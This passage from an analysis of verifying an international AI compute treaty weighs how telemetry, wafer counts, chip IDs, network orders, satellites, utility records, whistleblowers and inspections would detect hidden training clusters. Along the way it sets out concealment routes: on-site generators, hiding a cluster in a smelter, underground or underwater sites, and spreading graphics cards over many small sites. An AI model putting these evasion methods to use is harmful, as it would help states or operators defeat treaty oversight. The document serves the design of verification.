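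Inspectors could get much more detail from the processors themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a monitor can recognize training from readings that NVIDIA's management software already collects. These readings measure the physical effects of the computation, so the monitor doesn't need access to the model or its training data. The study tests the detector against attempts to evade it in five rounds.

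This approach suits cluster A because NVIDIA's graphics cards use the same management software as its data-center chips. Cerebras wafers and Huawei processors would need their own versions and new tests of what training looks like on them. Somebody always has to collect the readings from inside the server, so telemetry would help only at sites inspectors already know about.

### Concealment and on-site power

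A detection floor estimated from ordinary data centers may not apply to an operator who is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to conceal, but they don't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. That range includes clusters large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

An operator who generated electricity on site would not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on-site generation to become more common if governments encourage data centers to supply their own power. But aerial photographs can reveal the generators. At Colossus, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. For Colossus 2, it put turbines across the state border in Mississippi,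 so a monitor can't assume that the power plant will be next to the data center.

Generators for a 4-megawatt cluster would be much less noticeable, because many hospitals and factories have backup units of a similar size. The fuel deliveries might be easier to notice. Generators with 40 percent efficiency would burn about 24,000 liters of diesel a day, roughly one tanker truck, while backup units normally run for only a few hours a year. A gas pipeline would avoid the trucks but create another set of utility records. The generators would also give off 6 megawatts of waste heat, bringing the site's total to 10, though much of the generators' heat would leave through the exhaust.

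Builders could also hide the cluster inside a larger lawful facility. A 4-megawatt cluster would add less than 1 percent to the load of a 500-megawatt smelter, and its cooling equipment would be hard to pick out among the smelter's own. At a declared data center, inspectors could compare the electricity supply with the power rating of the chips they had counted. Baker and colleagues also suggest checks for hidden rooms in declared AI data centers.

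Underground sites are an old way to hide industrial heat from satellites. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors underground near Krasnoyarsk, with a combined thermal power of up to 6 gigawatts, and discharged their warm water into the Yenisei River. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that, with perfect mixing, the river might have been large enough to hide this heat from ASTER, a satellite sensor that can measure temperature differences of 0.2°C. By the same calculation, a 4-megawatt cluster would need about 5 cubic meters of river water per second, which a small river can supply.

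Monitors would have a better chance of finding an underground site during construction, when the operator has to remove large amounts of rock and soil. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction. Once a site is running, nearby sensors might pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion. The sensors have to be close to the site, and the operator can dampen the vibrations.

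Underwater sites seem less practical. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and found that power and cooling were feasible and that maintenance was the main obstacle. Technicians often have to unplug and clean optical transceivers by hand, which is very difficult in a sealed capsule. A satellite would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. But the operator would need pressure vessels from a shipyard and a specialized ship to lay the power cable, and monitors could track both.

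A smaller cluster would weaken the maintenance objection. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, while the baseline cluster would have one or two, so its operator could manage with far fewer spare parts and connections. Microsoft's experimental underwater module used 240 kilowatts, so a 4-megawatt cluster would need about 16 of them. But a cluster that small would also fit in an ordinary building, where technicians could reach it. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land the more likely way to evade a treaty.

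## What several kinds of evidence show together

Wafer counts, equipment sales, satellite images and utility records could each miss a secret cluster large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so monitors would use several of them at once. Combining them helps less if they fail for the same reasons.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers each have a 50 percent chance of revealing a cluster. If they fail independently, the chance that the cluster escapes all three is

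0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 percent. Now suppose that in 30 percent of cases a single cause disables all three layers, and that they are independent the rest of the time. The chance of escape is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.125 = 0.3875

or about 39 percent.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would not help much. Even if it caught every cluster that the weakness doesn't hide, the chance of escape would still be 30 percent. A layer without that weakness would reduce the chance to 19 percent, even though it would miss half of all clusters.

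The most worrying shared cause is a state that controls the fab, the electric utility and the site. Such a state could have the fab record working dies as scrap and the utility falsify a customer's bills. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and aerial photography needs access to the country's airspace, while satellites need no permission. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, where this problem would be worst. Cluster C is the most exposed, because SMIC could make its dies and a Chinese utility could power it. The dies for clusters A and B come from TSMC, which most governments don't control.

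Size is another shared cause of missed detections. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent because a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That argument is good for a large, disguised site, but a very small site would escape both methods, and so might a cluster inside a smelter.

An operator who stockpiled chips and switches before the treaty would avoid both the wafer and equipment records. Similarly, if a treaty identified AI chips by their HBM, fab, customs and site inspectors would all overlook chips that lack it.

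The chances that each layer misses a cluster can be multiplied only if the layers also cover the same way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose the method with the lowest chance of detection. If HBM records reveal 90 percent of clusters with HBM, and the other layers together reveal half of the clusters of either kind, only 5 percent of clusters with HBM would escape, compared with 50 percent of those without it. The operator might still choose HBM if the alternatives were too slow or expensive.

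### When each warning comes

Evidence is more useful if it arrives before the operator finishes training. The table gives an illustrative schedule for a cluster built from new chips. It assumes three months for wafer fabrication; two months for packaging, assembly and shipping; one month for installation; and 100 days for the training run.

| Evidence | When it first exists | Time left before training ends |
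|---|---|---|
| Wafers entering production | 180 days before the run | 280 days |
| Orders for network equipment | 120 days before | 220 days |
| Finished dies leaving the fab | 90 days before | 190 days |
| Cooling equipment at the site | 60 days before | 160 days |
| First monthly electricity bill | 30 days into the run | 70 days |

Network orders could come much earlier during a shortage, since some customers reserve optical parts a year or two ahead.

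Wafer records give less warning than they seem to, because inspectors can't call a die missing until it is overdue. If lawful dies take up to four months to reach a declared data center, the cluster's dies would become suspicious only 30 days into the run, no earlier than the first electricity bill. To get an earlier warning, inspectors would need a record of every transfer between companies, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks for each.

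Investigating a warning also takes time. In the earlier example of a search for a 10-megawatt cluster, inspectors had 269 sites to visit after removing registered data centers from the list. If ten teams each visited two sites a week, they would need more than 13 weeks, which is nearly the whole run. Registering cryptocurrency mines too would cut this to about six weeks.

Finding the cluster after training ends may be too late to contain the model. A model with 290 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 580 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Other states could still punish the violation, and that prospect might deter some operators, but the states couldn't be sure of recovering every copy.

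A cluster small enough to stay below the satellite detection floor takes longer to train a model, which gives people more time to notice or report it. If the chance of a leak were 5 percent a month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16 percent over 100 days and 71 percent over the two years allowed in Rahman's simulation.

None of the early warnings applies to chips and network equipment that the operator already owned when the treaty began. To detect those, monitors would have to rely on old sales records, signs of activity at the site, and what people tell them.

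### Whether to track chips or search for sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centers. They think a state could hide several clusters of 5,000 chips and use them for the same training run. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, which is not much for a government. The US Navy, for example, has around 100 reactors, each of which can generate tens of megawatts or more.

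They also argue that searching for data centers would be wasteful and intrusive. In 2024, they estimated that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to work other than AI, though the AI share has probably grown since then. Some data centers also hold classified networks. By contrast, they count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. They would still monitor data-center construction as a second source of evidence.

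Koopmanschap and Barten agree that small sites are hard to find. They argue that inspectors who tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. But they expect this initial search to be the first part of verification to fail as a treaty has to control smaller amounts of computing. Tracking new chips wouldn't reveal those that a state had already hidden.

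Scher and Thiergart's plan also depends on this initial search, because it locates existing chips through declarations and inspections before tracking them. The two works therefore disagree more about how much good tracking can make up for a difficult search than about how difficult the search is.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four bottlenecks in chip production: HBM, TSMC's advanced packaging, advanced logic fabs, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and come only from ASML. None of the three example clusters uses HBM, and all three can probably do without TSMC's packaging. SMIC makes its advanced chips without EUV machines, so advanced logic fabs are the only bottleneck that applies to all three clusters. There are still few enough of these fabs to monitor, so the premise that the supply chain is narrow holds in a weaker form.

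Without HBM, inspectors would also lose a useful check on whether a fab is hiding chips. Suppose a fab hid enough working dies for 3,000 processors by recording them as scrap. If each processor used eight HBM stacks, somebody would also have to obtain 24,000 stacks without leaving a record. Graphics memory and low-power memory are so common that a similar purchase would reveal little. Inspectors would therefore have to rely much more on the fab's own yield data.

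Chips are an imprecise target for cluster A, because most owners of similar cards use them for games or graphics. Tracking every card would be more intrusive than looking for buildings with large power loads. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that pooling gaming cards could cause major problems for verification and privacy, and they cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large effort of this kind, so for cluster A they rely more on people than on chip records.

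Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that chip tracking would still work at low computing thresholds, but they exclude consumer hardware, so their conclusion doesn't cover a cluster of gaming cards.

Searching for hidden clusters only at the start of a treaty would not be enough if consumer cards remained untracked, because a state could buy a new cluster at any time. Even for chips with HBM, a single early search might not be enough, because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would require only about 1,000 two years later. A hidden site with 1,000 chips might therefore be too small to matter when a treaty began but large enough two years later, without any new purchases.

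Koopmanschap and Barten examine several thresholds, but consider each only at a single point in time. Inspectors would have to repeat the search whenever the threshold fell, unless the initial search had found even the small sites.

Whether the site search fails before chip tracking depends on the cluster. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, cluster A would draw enough power that satellites would have a good chance of finding it. But its cards could come from many resellers, so chip tracking might fail while the site search still worked. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, both methods would have trouble.

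Cluster B fits Koopmanschap and Barten's argument better. Its wafers have a single designer and are easy to count, while a small site could be hard to find. Whether the argument fits cluster C depends on how much access inspectors have to SMIC. If they can't check the fab's data, satellite imagery might be one of the few sources the state can't falsify.

The case for using both chip tracking and satellites is therefore stronger for clusters without HBM. Chip tracking has fewer checkpoints for these clusters, and it may fail to detect cluster A even at sizes where satellites work well.

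### People and inspections

People have to buy, install and use the chips in a training cluster, whatever kind of memory the chips have. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from these people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Large AI projects involve hundreds of potential sources. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and these counts probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

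A state hiding a cluster might monitor its employees' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted equally long, the state couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also use a supervised computer to check declarations about their own work. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret cluster might still notice that a declared project had used less computing than the state claimed.

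These visits would work best at declared projects, because a state wouldn't willingly send staff from a secret one. Inspectors could look for missing people by comparing staff lists with publications and social media. Colleagues might also mention that someone had moved to a project nobody would discuss.

Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody intends to report it, because people who are lying may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without a state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, countries may find it hard to judge secret evidence from a rival government.

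The number of people matters a great deal. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the cluster, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent. With 30 people, it would be only 14 percent. A state could reduce both figures by choosing loyal employees, watching them closely and telling each of them very little. These precautions affect the whole staff, so the chances aren't really independent. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people an AI project needs.

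Building a cluster without HBM could increase the number of people who know about it. Cluster C needs a new chip, which someone has to design and write software for. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and the company tests the chips for anomalies. Cluster A would need fewer specialists, since its cards and their software are standard products.

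A tip may not prove anything by itself, but it can help inspectors decide where to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, six of the eight proposals they compare include challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects a violation, and five protect whistleblowers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also suggest challenge inspections for checking the equipment in declared data centers.

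Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement, because inspectors first need a suspicious site to visit. Harack and colleagues write that a state can show inspectors its declared computers but would find it much harder to prove that it has no others.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the organization more closely, and in extreme cases demanding that the state switch off its declared clusters. A hidden cluster could keep running while the declared ones were off. A treaty could also count refusing an inspection as a violation, which would give inspectors grounds to act even if they never got inside.

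### The example clusters against each layer

The table applies each layer to an undeclared cluster for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column divides cluster A among sites with 13 cards each, which keeps every site below the draft treaty's memory limit. A 100-day run would need about 440 to 1,000 of these sites. A two-year run would need 60 to 140, or perhaps 160 to 370 if the slow links wasted as much computing as in Rahman's simulation of a run this size.

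The verdicts are judgments, not measured detection rates. "Good" means that the layer would probably reveal the cluster or, for inspections, confirm a suspicion. "Fair" means that it might, and "poor" means that it probably wouldn't.

| Layer | A: graphics cards | B: wafer-sized processors | C: large die, ordinary memory | A over many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM records | None: the cards use GDDR | None: the wafers use SRAM and external DRAM | None: the chips use LPDDR | None: the cards use GDDR |
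| Wafer counts | Poor: 120–270 wafers are hard to notice among those for gaming cards | Good: inspectors can count whole wafers without estimating yield | Poor: uncertainty about yield could hide the dies, and the state may control the data | Poor: the dies are the same as for gaming cards |
| Chip IDs and sales records | Poor: the cards pass through many resellers | Good: Cerebras is the only supplier | Fair: the IDs help if inspectors can watch the fab test its dies | Poor: an order for 13 cards looks ordinary |
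| Network equipment | Poor: the cluster may need only 33 switches | Fair: the training units are distinctive, but ordinary servers might replace them | Poor: a state-controlled cloud company could divert spares | None: each site needs little more than an internet connection |
| Satellite images | Poor: most versions draw less than 10 MW | Fair: the cluster draws 6–21 MW and probably needs more chillers | Poor: most versions draw less than 10 MW | None: each site draws only 7–15 kW |
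| Utility records | Fair: the load is steady, but many lawful sites look similar | Fair: the load is larger, but still has look-alikes | Poor: the state may control the utility | None: each site uses as much power as 6–12 American homes |
| Human sources | Fair: buyers, installers and engineers could talk | Fair: the supplier's staff may also know the customer | Fair: many people know about the chip, but the state can watch them | Fair: many people may visit the sites, but few need to know their purpose |
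| Challenge inspections | Good: thousands of networked cards are hard to explain | Good: the wafers are unmistakable | Fair: the state may refuse or delay entry | Poor: 13 cards break no rule unless they belong to a larger cluster |

The good verdicts for cluster B depend on honest records from TSMC and Cerebras. If the United States were cheating, it could pressure Cerebras, but it would also have to get around TSMC's wafer count.

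They also assume that the operator builds a separate cluster. OpenAI's 750-megawatt order would be roughly 16,000 to 25,000 wafers, based on the earlier estimates of power per wafer. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at most about 3 percent of a fleet that size. If a lawful owner secretly used those wafers for training, the sales records and the power supply would both look normal. Inspectors would need monitoring inside the data center to detect the training.

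Most of the poor verdicts for cluster C arise because the state may control the source of the evidence. Combining those layers would therefore add much less protection than multiplying their chances suggests. Better access to SMIC would help most with the wafer counts and chip IDs, while foreign satellites and intelligence would provide evidence that the state doesn't control.

Spreading cluster A over many sites defeats most of the physical layers. People remain the best source, but a technician who installs two servers in a rented office might believe they are for rendering films. Inspectors who entered a site might find part of the model and the addresses of other sites on the machines. They would need to copy this information before the operator erased it, then reach the other sites before the operator moved the cards.
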